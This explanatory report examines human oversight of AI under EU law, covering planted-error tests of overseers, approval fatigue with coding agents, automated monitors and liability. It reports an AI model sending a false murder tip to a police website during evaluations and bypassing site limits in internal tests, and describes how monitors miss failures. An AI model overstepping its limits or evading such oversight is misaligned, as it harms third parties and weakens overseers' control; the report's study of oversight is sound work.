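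Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal way to select cases, called conformal prediction. The system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system decides if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. In experiments on certain tasks, limiting people to the answers in the set made the joint decisions more accurate. The method is better suited to tasks with a known right answer, such as identifying an object in a picture, than to hiring, where nobody can be sure who would have done the job best.

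### How to test an overseer

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have attended training. This takes little effort, but staff can pass without ever catching an error. Researchers can also observe whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. This gives direct evidence, but it requires expertise and time, and the results may not apply to another workplace.

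The employer can test the recruiter directly by inserting applications that the tool is known to have ranked wrongly. For example, testers might invent an applicant with ten years of experience and have the tool read it as one year. They also need applications that the tool ranked correctly, because otherwise a recruiter who rejects every ranking would get a perfect score.

Suppose the recruiter catches 30 of 50 planted errors. The detection rate is 60%, with a standard error of

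√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 46% to 74%. The recruiter may therefore miss anywhere from about a quarter to just over half of such errors. Halving the width of the interval would require four times as many planted errors.

The employer also needs to know the false-override rate, which is the share of correct rankings that the recruiter reverses. If 5% of the tool's rankings are wrong and the recruiter catches 60% of them, review reduces the number of errors only if the recruiter reverses fewer than 3.2% of the correct ones. If the recruiter reverses four of 200 correct rankings in a test, the rate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 5%, so the employer still can't tell whether review helps. At the same 2% rate, the test would need around 1,000 correct rankings for the whole interval to fall below 3.2%, and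 even that assumes the 60% detection rate is accurate.

At ten minutes per case, the 250-case test would take the recruiter six working days. An employer with many recruiters could pool their results, but it would then learn only about the average recruiter.

A concentrated test may also overestimate the recruiter's ability to find errors, because a fifth of its cases are wrong and people find more errors when errors are common. Adding two fictional applicants a day to the recruiter's ordinary work for 25 days would be more realistic. X-ray screening already uses a similar method, in which software called Threat Image Projection shows screeners fictional dangerous items at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells them whether they spotted each one.

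Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), is more cautious. In its guide to human oversight, it recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs, but use it only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real error. This is a good reason not to show a doctor a false insulin dose for a real patient. It is a weaker reason not to use a fictional applicant, provided the software removes the application before it affects anyone else's rank.

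Planted errors work well for misread facts but less well for fairness, because fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, as Langer and colleagues point out. A test can still show whether the recruiter treats groups differently. Suppose the 50 wrongly ranked applicants were 25 men and 25 women, and the recruiter corrected the rankings of 18 men and 12 women. The gap is large, but with so few cases, chance could still explain it (*z* = 1.7).

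For real applications, AESIA recommends logging both the system's proposal and the person's final action. Recording reasons is useful too, but Sterz and colleagues note that overseers who have to file a report after every override may let a bad output pass to avoid writing one. The employer could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the recruiter agreed with the tool.

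Someone should then audit the overrides. A second recruiter can reassess a sample of the affected applications without knowing what the tool or the first recruiter decided. If fewer than half of the overrides were right, review is adding errors. The rate at which reviewers agree with the tool is weak evidence on its own, even when it is high. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that police using VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, agreed with it 95% of the time.

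### What the guidance recommends, and on what evidence

The EDPS and AESIA both recommend training, clear interfaces and understandable outputs, in documents that are not binding. They differ more on how many of a system's actions a person should check. AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many, while the EDPS accepts a carefully designed sample. AESIA's approach would protect more applicants, but the employer would have to hire four more recruiters or use the tool for fewer jobs.

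The draft European standard EN 18229-1 may eventually matter more, because following it should bring a presumption of conformity. VDE's list of its topics includes how oversight relates to risk management and how providers build oversight into a system, but not a test of how many errors overseers catch.

Other work on compliance has the same gap. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them. Five of its seven methods for technical robustness are empirical tests, such as deliberately attacking the system, but all seven of its methods for human oversight are checks of procedures or features, such as confirming that an operator can take control.

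The evidence for the recommended measures varies a great deal.

| Measure | Who recommends or describes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about a case before accepting the output | Sterz and colleagues, EDPS | Experiments found that it partly counters anchoring. |
| Practising on the system's failures | EDPS, AESIA | Research on process control found less automation bias, but the effects of training are inconsistent across studies. |
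| Explaining outputs | EDPS, AESIA | Many experiments have tested it, with mixed results. |
| Inserting fictional cases into live work | EDPS | X-ray screeners already work with it, but the EDPS gives no figures on its effect. |
| Adding a second reviewer | EDPS | The EDPS refers to laboratory work but gives no results. |
| Better job design and incentives | Sterz and colleagues, EDPS | Support comes from work psychology and from failures such as Robodebt. |
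| Separate real-time, systemic and compliance roles | Gaube and colleagues | This rests on expert judgment and four worked examples. |

Expert judgment has some value, and some needs are clear without a trial, such as a recruiter being able to open the application. But several measures take a lot of staff time, and an employer cannot assume that they are worth it.

None of these documents sets a pass mark for overseers. Suppose the employer hires five recruiters to review all 200 files, and each performs at the rates in the test. They correct six of the ten wrong rankings and miss four, but they also reverse about four of the 190 correct ones. The day's errors fall from ten to about eight. Hiring the recruiters may be worthwhile if they also hear applicants out and explain decisions, but if the aim is only to reduce errors, the employer should compare their cost with that of improving the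 tool.

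## Can people oversee AI agents that act on their own?

People can oversee AI agents to some extent, but approving every action is a poor way to do it. In a 2026 test, people who had to approve a coding agent's commands refused only about one in seven dangerous ones. It seems more practical to set limits beforehand and stop the agent when something goes wrong, though there is little evidence yet on how well this works.

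### From one ranking to thousands of actions

An AI agent carries out a task by taking many actions on its own, such as running code or using websites. Suppose the employer in the hiring example replaces its ranking tool with an agent that reads applications, looks up former employers, emails questions to applicants and books interviews. If the agent takes 15 actions for each of 200 applicants a day, a recruiter who had to approve every action would have less than ten seconds for each of the 3,000 requests in an eight-hour day.

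The recruiter also has no single output to review. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a full diary. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on them. No single refusal looks wrong, yet the leader ends up neglecting students without having decided to.

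Small risks add up too. If each of 300 actions independently has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Harm may also occur before anyone can review the action. A bad ranking has no effect until the recruiter acts on it, but an email reaches the applicant at once.

Several agents can cause harm together even if each stays within its permissions. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a business deal and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. If information from the first agent reaches the second agent's messages, the organisation breaches its confidentiality barrier. Someone who checks each agent's actions separately will find nothing wrong.

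### Approving one action at a time

Most evidence on supervising agents comes from software development, where coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. This high rate alone does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe.

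Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use an AI agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default.

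Independent research also points to approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests with less and less thought as they pile up. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was almost as high among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) as among the others (67%). Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

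Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve agents' actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of the rest. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests, and the difference remained. The answers are self-reported and the sample does not represent developers in general.

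Many approval requests also give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a short command to run a script can look routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

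*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending a reviewer more requests can make an agent less safe. A rough calculation with Anthropic's figures illustrates this. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly, and the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. Reviewing everything catches 2.5 × 0.17 + 7.5 × 0.05 = 0.8 dangerous actions. If software instead selects 50 actions that include eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches 8 × 0.17, or about 1.4, which is better but still misses most of the dangerous actions.

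### Watching and interrupting

Users with more experience approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, found that new users of its coding agent let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. The experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

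Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to actively monitoring the agent, and argues that laws should not require people to approve every action. This is plausible, but the company sells the agent, and the figures do not show that users interrupt at the right moments. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Software is also easier to test than most work, including recruitment, because a developer can run the code and see if it fails.

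People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single steps. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Some of those rejections were probably about taste or efficiency, but a plan at least lets users see where the work is heading.

Watching an agent is also tiring. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating overseers between tasks, splitting long jobs into shifts, and tracking whether people disagree with the agent less often as they tire.

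An organisation can also test its overseers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the organisation's policy states. It recommends measuring how long people take to approve proposals and how often they refuse them. It also recommends adding deliberately wrong proposals, which the software blocks before they take effect. This is much like planting wrongly ranked applications among the recruiter's files.

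### How long it takes to notice and to stop

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had instructed the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, a date that CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* also gives.

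The website's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the impact of this and similar cases minimal. But Anthropic's oversight did not limit the harm here. If a detective had received the tip, 81 days would have been long enough to waste a lot of work or upset the victim's family.

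A second case concerns how quickly people can stop an agent once they decide to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safety measures. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), they include a central halt order that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds. OpenAI also trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

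An agent can keep doing harm until someone notices the problem, decides to stop it and does so. An agent that acts every two seconds can take 17 more actions in 35 seconds, or about 3.5 million in 81 days. A fast stop is therefore useful mainly when detection is also fast. Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has already done. If the hiring agent has sent 50 mistaken rejections, someone still has to find the applicants and write to them.

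Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the Philadelphia incident and others. Such a limit does not depend on anyone noticing a bad action in time.

### Setting limits beforehand

Baum and colleagues develop this idea into a proposal they call anticipatory oversight. Before an agent starts, the person responsible for it writes down what they want it to do and under what conditions. The agent then works within these terms, and the person later inspects its record and revises them. The terms cover four things, which the employer could fill in for the hiring agent as follows:

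- **Purposes:** find suitable applicants for the post and invite them to an interview.
- **Boundaries:** read applications and book interviews, but send no rejections and search no social media.
- **Considerations:** treat a career break as neutral, and give applicants time to reply.
- **Escalation triggers:** stop and ask a recruiter if a diploma is unreadable, or if the agent invites women at less than 80% of the rate for men.

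The agent must respond to its written instructions, and software must enforce the most important limits whatever the agent does, for instance by denying it access to the function that sends rejections. Baum and colleagues also require that the instructions preserve reasons and exceptions, that people can check the agent's record against them, and that revising them reliably changes what the agent does next.

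Nobody can foresee every case, so the proposal relies on inspection to reveal what the terms left out. After a week of refusals, the research leader might realize that students should take priority. By then some students have already gone without help, and if a harm is irreversible, inspecting afterward cannot undo it. Inspection also takes up time that the agent was supposed to save, and Baum and colleagues warn that documents and review meetings can create an illusion of control. They restrict their account to a single person responsible for one or more agents, so it does not yet cover Janssen's two agents if they work for different people.

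The person responsible would have to explain any harm within the scope of their role, even if they were not at fault. The provider would also have to answer for the harm if its software failed to enforce the terms. This could keep the recruiter from becoming a moral crumple zone, but only if having to explain harm does not turn into being blamed for failures the recruiter could not prevent.

### Would this satisfy the AI Act?

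Article 14 applies only to agents that are high-risk under Article 6. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it is used for, not on how independently it acts. The hiring agent is high-risk for the same reasons as the ranking tool. An agent that writes code or manages someone's email will usually not be high-risk, so Article 14 would not cover most of the uses in the studies above.

A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because an employer might buy one to manage diaries and then use it to screen applicants. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The employer could then have to design the means of oversight as well as appoint the overseer. Baum and colleagues add that it is unclear whether merely writing detailed terms for an agent could count as a "substantial modification", which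 would have the same effect.

For high-risk agents, Baum and colleagues match their proposal to four of the five abilities that Article 14 requires. A readable record helps people monitor the agent, terms that preserve reasons help them interpret what it does, and revisable terms together with enforced limits help them override and stop it. Baum and colleagues do not match anything to the fifth ability, staying aware of automation bias, which also matters here because an overseer may too readily believe the agent's own account of its work.

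Limits set in advance would probably not satisfy Article 14 on their own. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation", and preset limits do not give them that ability. The proposal is more likely to comply if the employer combines it with a working stop control, alerts that reach a recruiter in time, and a delay before any irreversible action. Baum and colleagues present it as a complement to live intervention. They say organisations should postpone using an agent that cannot meet their conditions, but they leave open whether using it anyway would breach Article 14.

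The employer would also need evidence that the recruiter could have intervened. Janssen explains that an ordinary log records what an agent did and when, but not whether anyone had the authority and enough time to stop it. The employer's log would have to include that information too.

Meeting Article 14 of the AI Act would not guarantee compliance with the GDPR. If the hiring agent rejected people within limits the recruiter had set, each rejection would still be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

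### Using AI to monitor AI

An automated monitor can check every action without getting tired. In Anthropic's test, the company's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%) and did equally well in long sessions. The human testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so also requiring human approval would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%. The test did not measure how often the check blocks safe commands.

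Monitoring can also cover more records than people could ever read. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each of those would need about 90 years of full-time work.

The same investigation shows why someone must check the monitor. An earlier search, also run by an AI agent, had missed some transcripts that contained an incident from January 2026. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. The later search was far wider, but it also used Claude to judge Claude's behavior, and a monitor may share the weaknesses of the model it monitors.

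Outside testing can reduce this problem. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's check for coding agents with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic improved the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the test with human reviewers. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

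Random checks by people are of limited use for finding rare failures. Suppose a monitor approves 100,000 actions, and a person examines 1,000 at random and finds nothing wrong. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 harmful actions. Planting known failures tests the monitor more efficiently, but only for the kinds of failure the testers have thought of.

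Article 14 requires people to oversee the system however well a monitor works. They cannot delegate the decision about what the monitor should look for. A monitor built to catch deleted files and leaked passwords would miss every one of the research leader's refusals to students, because nobody had identified those refusals as something to check for.

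## Should the law rely on human overseers at all?

The law can reasonably rely on human overseers where tests show that they reduce harm, but most oversight laws require no such tests. Critics argue that untested oversight is worse than none, because the promise of a human check can win approval for a bad system. The alternatives range from banning some uses of AI to letting systems decide alone and hearing complaints afterwards.

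### Green's critique

Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes the best-known version of the argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may depart from a system's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

Green's first premise is that people cannot do what these policies require of them. The experiments on error detection largely support this, although the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County and the best bail judges are exceptions. These exceptions do not defeat the argument, which depends only on the claim that legislators cannot assume an untested overseer will succeed.

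The second premise is that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. Suppose a city council wants to buy the ranking tool from the hiring example, and critics show that it is unreliable. The council can reply that a recruiter makes the final decision, which answers the objection without improving the tool. Wisconsin's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because they remained free to disregard it.

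The third premise is that responsibility then moves away from the agency that bought the system and the vendor that sold it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to an image from a shop's camera. Green cites the case as an example of police blaming the investigators. The investigators deserved some of the blame, but they had not chosen the software or decided how the department would use it. Blaming them protected the department, which makes the case another example of the moral crumple zone.

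The second premise is the hardest to prove, because it concerns what governments would have done otherwise. Robodebt suggests that some would have gone ahead anyway, since the Australian government launched the scheme even after removing most of the human checking from its debt process. Green's examples show that officials and courts use oversight as a justification, but not how often it changes the decision.

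Green has since applied the criticism to companies. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises Green's comments to the Financial Times about Google closing Gmail accounts. Green said that overseers have to review many cases in little time, and that people may be poor judges of such bans anyway.

### Institutional oversight

Green proposes that institutional oversight replace human oversight as the main way of regulating government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and support any human oversight it proposes with empirical evidence. The public would then be able to review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

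The city council would have to explain why ranking applicants is a suitable way to choose staff. It would also have to show that recruiters correct more of the tool's errors than they introduce themselves, and run an experiment if no evidence exists. Residents could then challenge both claims before elected councillors voted on whether to approve the tool. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, by contrast, the council only has to describe its oversight measures and report its assessment to an authority. It does not have to prove that the measures work or wait for approval.

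Democratic review has its own weaknesses. Councillors may understand the tool no better than the recruiter does, and a majority may approve a system whose errors fall on a minority. Elected politicians made the Dutch rules under which parents lost a year's childcare allowance over a missing signature. The proposal also suits private employers poorly, since they have no electorate. A regulator could license their systems instead, but that would lack the public consent Green wants.

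Laux supports the demand for evidence but cautions that people can agree fairly easily that fewer deaths or injuries mean better oversight, while for fundamental rights they first have to agree on what a good outcome is. A written justification full of figures can hide their disagreement about this.

### Humanwashing

Green was writing about government, but companies also have reasons to advertise a human check. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental virtues. They use the term "humanwashing" for language about humans in the loop that presents a system as favorably as possible and leaves out its weaknesses.

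The phrase "human in the loop" misleads because "in the loop" means different things in robotics and everyday speech. In a robot's control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, so a person in that loop changes what the machine does next. In everyday speech, a colleague who keeps you "in the loop" informs you and usually expects no action. A company can therefore describe a recruiter who only receives rankings as being in the loop, while customers may think the recruiter controls the rankings.

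Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human overseer has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. If there is no evident effect, the claim of human oversight is probably humanwashing. These are useful questions for a buyer to ask a provider, though a missing study does not prove that a reviewer is useless. The paper is an argument about language and does not measure how common humanwashing is.

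### What defenders can reply

One reply is that the AI Act avoids the mistake Green describes because Article 14 adds to the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) notes that the recent postponement left the duties on risk management, data governance and oversight unchanged.

The reply works for systems that the Act treats as high-risk. But a human reviewer can also help take a system out of that category under Article 6(3), and meaningful human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR. In both cases the person replaces other protections. The Commission's draft guidelines close part of this gap. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), adding a person does not change a system's classification under the draft if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. A recruiter with no override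 button would therefore not change the classification, but one who has the button and never has time to use it still might.

Another reply is that imperfect review may still be better than none. Walter makes this argument directly against Green, citing the Allegheny workers, and concludes that oversight should be implemented more carefully rather than abandoned.

Whether this answers Green depends on whether reviewed decisions are compared with the tool's own output or with the decisions recruiters would make without it. Suppose recruiters working without the tool make 12 errors in 200 applications. A poor tool makes 20, and a recruiter who reviews its rankings reduces them to 16. Review has removed a fifth of the tool's errors, but applicants would have been better off if the employer had never bought it. If a better tool makes 10 errors and review reduces them to 8, applicants benefit from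 both the tool and the review. Walter is asking whether review improves a system already in use, while Green is asking whether the promise of review led someone to adopt a system they should have rejected.

Defenders can also point out that people value being able to reach a person who will consider their circumstances, which a city council vote cannot provide. Like the argument from dignity, this supports a right to contact someone more than a duty to check every decision. That right is compatible with Green's proposal, since an agency could get public approval for a system and still give everyone the system rejects someone to talk to.

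### The alternatives compared

The alternatives differ in what they prevent and in who has to do the work.

| Approach | What it prevents | What it costs | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning a use | All harm from that use of AI, but not from the human decisions that replace it | Any benefit the system would have brought | Organisations that lose the tool and people it would have helped |
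| Testing overseers before deployment | Reliance on reviewers who do not reduce harm | Staff time and delay | The provider or deployer |
| Institutional checks on overseers | Harm from biased, self-interested or captured overseers | More staff, and experience lost through rotation | The deployer or the oversight body |
| Independent audits | The continuation of faults that show across many cases | Fees and access to data | The organisation, and the people harmed before the audit |
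| Appeal after the decision | Lasting harm to people who appeal successfully | Time to review contested cases | The person affected |
| Full automation | Errors that reviewers would have added | Human attention to unusual cases | People whose circumstances the system does not capture |

Bans are the only option that does not depend on anyone noticing an error. The AI Act uses them for a short list of practices. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer employees' emotions at work, even if a manager checks the results, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. A ban makes sense when the harm is severe or the method has little scientific basis. It is harder to justify for a tool that ranks job applicants and might be fairer than the recruiters it assists.

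Walter proposed mandatory tests of human oversight as part of the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale. In their simplest form, the tests would compare the results under human oversight with those the system would have produced without intervention. The final AI Act contains no such test.

Walter has given two different answers to what should happen when overseers fail. In the policy brief, Walter proposes that the law limit or prohibit human oversight. In an opinion piece for The Parliament Magazine, Walter calls for randomised controlled trials and argues that a system should not go into use in its current form if it shows biases that oversight cannot prevent. The two answers suit different systems, because an employer can remove the reviewer if the tool is acceptable alone, but has to stop using the tool if it was acceptable only because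 someone would correct it.

A trial can be expensive. Suppose review reduces the error rate from 5% to 4%, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance. If they compare separate groups of applications, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.01² ≈ 6,700

At ten minutes per application, the reviewed group alone would take a recruiter about 160 working days. Comparing the tool's and the recruiter's answers on the same applications would require fewer cases, but in either design someone has to establish the right answers independently. A provider could spread the expense over many customers, though its results might not hold for an employer with a higher quota. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers already neglects context as a cause of automation bias.

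Laux proposes **institutional checks** that keep human overseers but treat them as a risk to manage. He prefers panels to single reviewers for some tasks, and considers two people almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgment. Two reviewers who disagree have no majority, but if three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78% of the time. The gain shrinks if all three tend to make the same mistakes, as they may well do when looking at the same misleading score.

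**Audits** can find differences between groups that a recruiter cannot see in a single application. An auditor's independence is easily compromised if the provider chooses and pays the auditor, who will want to be hired again. Laux suggests rotating auditors but admits that this can prevent them from building expertise. An annual audit may also come too late for everyone the system rejected in the previous 11 months.

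Appeals use reviewers' time more efficiently. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 50 of 1,000 rejected applicants. Of these 50, 20 appeal, along with 60 applicants whom the tool rejected correctly. A quarter of the reviewer's cases are now errors, compared with 5% of all rejections. To reduce the number of errors, the reviewer must be more than three times as likely to reverse a wrong rejection as a right one, instead of more than 19 times. Appellants also bring new information. But a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors among the appeals would help only 12 of the 50 wrongly rejected applicants, because 30 of them never appealed. People who don't appeal may be the least confident or the least informed, and an employer has little reason to encourage them to do so.

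Full automation makes sense where human reviewers make results worse and nobody gains much from having a person review the case. Airbus already builds flight controls that normally block pilot commands beyond safe limits. During negotiations on the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed an exception to the overseer's power to interrupt a system where interrupting it would increase risks or harm performance. The final text omits this exception, so deployers must assign overseers to high-risk systems even when they have good evidence that those overseers do harm.

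An employer could combine several of these options. For the ranking tool, a test before deployment, regular audits and an accessible appeal would probably protect applicants better than 200 hurried approvals a day. For an insulin pump, an appeal would come too late to prevent the harm.

### Who pays when oversight fails

Unlike the other safeguards, liability can compensate people even when nobody could have caught the error. It also gives companies a reason to prevent harm in whatever way works best, with or without a reviewer.

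In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who had to prove that someone was at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed a causal link between the fault and the system's output. But the proposal excluded harm from a human decision in which the AI system had only provided information or advice. Wilson and colleagues note in *Humanwashing* that this exclusion would have rewarded organisations for describing a system as having a human in the loop. The proposal would probably have excluded harm from the recruiter's decisions too.

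The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal. Parliament debated the gap again in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Socialist and Green members called for new legislation, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses the harder problem of how any new law should divide responsibility among the companies that build and use a system.

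The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, is the main measure that remains at EU level. It makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. According to *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), a country-by-country overview by the law firm Wolf Theiss, claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, courts presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

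If a diagnostic system misses a tumour and a doctor accepts the result, the manufacturer may argue that the system was not defective because it was safe enough for a trained doctor to use. But if the patient proves that it was defective, the doctor's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, because Article 13 of the directive does not allow a reduction for the acts of third parties. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a missing override control could also help the patient prove the defect.

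The rejected job applicant gains much less from the directive, which covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Its preamble states that discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability on their own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries the agent causes but not for money it loses. JPMorgan makes the customer bear losses from its agent.

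*Directive 2024/2853* (EUR-Lex, 2024) preserves national claims that do not depend on a product defect, such as those based on a contract or a warranty. An applicant can also sue the employer under equality law, or seek compensation under the GDPR for unlawful automated decisions. In those cases the applicant needs evidence held by the employer, without the help the withdrawn directive might have given.

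Member states must put the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. By late summer, three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 had draft legislation, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Slovakia has since finished. In late November, Wolf Theiss still listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as incomplete.

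If a country is late to transpose the new directive, an injured person generally cannot rely on it against a private company in the meantime. Bulgaria's draft law would address this by applying retroactively. The new rules also cover only products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, so harm from an older system falls under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

Contracts between businesses could fill some of the gaps. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that neither customers nor regulators can easily see whether oversight is real, so a provider should pledge to pay if it fails. Because failures are hard to prove, the pledge has to exceed the loss. If a customer can prove only half of the failures, the pledge must be at least twice the loss for the customer to break even on average. Some courts will not enforce such a sum, and insurers' January 2026 exclusions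 for generative AI make it harder for providers to promise one. The money would also go to the employer that bought the tool, so the job applicant would have to bring a separate claim.

Individual overseers rarely have to pay fines or compensation themselves. The AI Act's fines fall on organisations, the Product Liability Directive does not make someone liable merely for using a product at work, and employers in most European countries must compensate outsiders for harm their staff cause on the job. But doctors and some other professionals can be liable for negligence, and any employee can face discipline or dismissal.

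Laux raises the possibility of extending liability to overseers who fail through intent or negligence. It would be fair to hold a recruiter liable for deliberately approving rankings that favour one ethnic group. To avoid creating another moral crumple zone, a court would first need to ask how much time, information and authority the employer had given the recruiter.

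## Does human oversight protect political and economic self-determination?

Human oversight can protect people's control over their own lives when an AI system treats them wrongly, but it does little to protect a community's control over its politics and economy. An overseer can reopen a courier's account or correct a benefit decision, but usually cannot change who owns the system, what it is for, or whether people can do without it.

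### A person's choices and a people's

Self-determination is the ability of individuals or political communities to decide their own affairs. International law mostly uses the word for communities. Article 1 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives all peoples the right to determine their political status and pursue their economic, social and cultural development.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised an individual right to informational self-determination on 15 December 1983, in a case about a national census. Under this right, people can in principle decide who may have their personal data and how others may use it. The state can limit this right only through a clear law that serves an overriding public interest. The court allowed most of the census but struck down rules on sharing the answers with other authorities.

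The court also explained why this individual right matters to everyone. People who cannot tell what the authorities know about them may try not to attract attention, for instance by staying away from a protest. This harms democracy, which depends on citizens taking part. Muller sees the same danger in facial recognition, which removes the anonymity of being in a crowd. A person who checks every match may spare a wrongly identified protester a visit from the police, but the cameras have still scanned everyone else, and some of them may not come next time.

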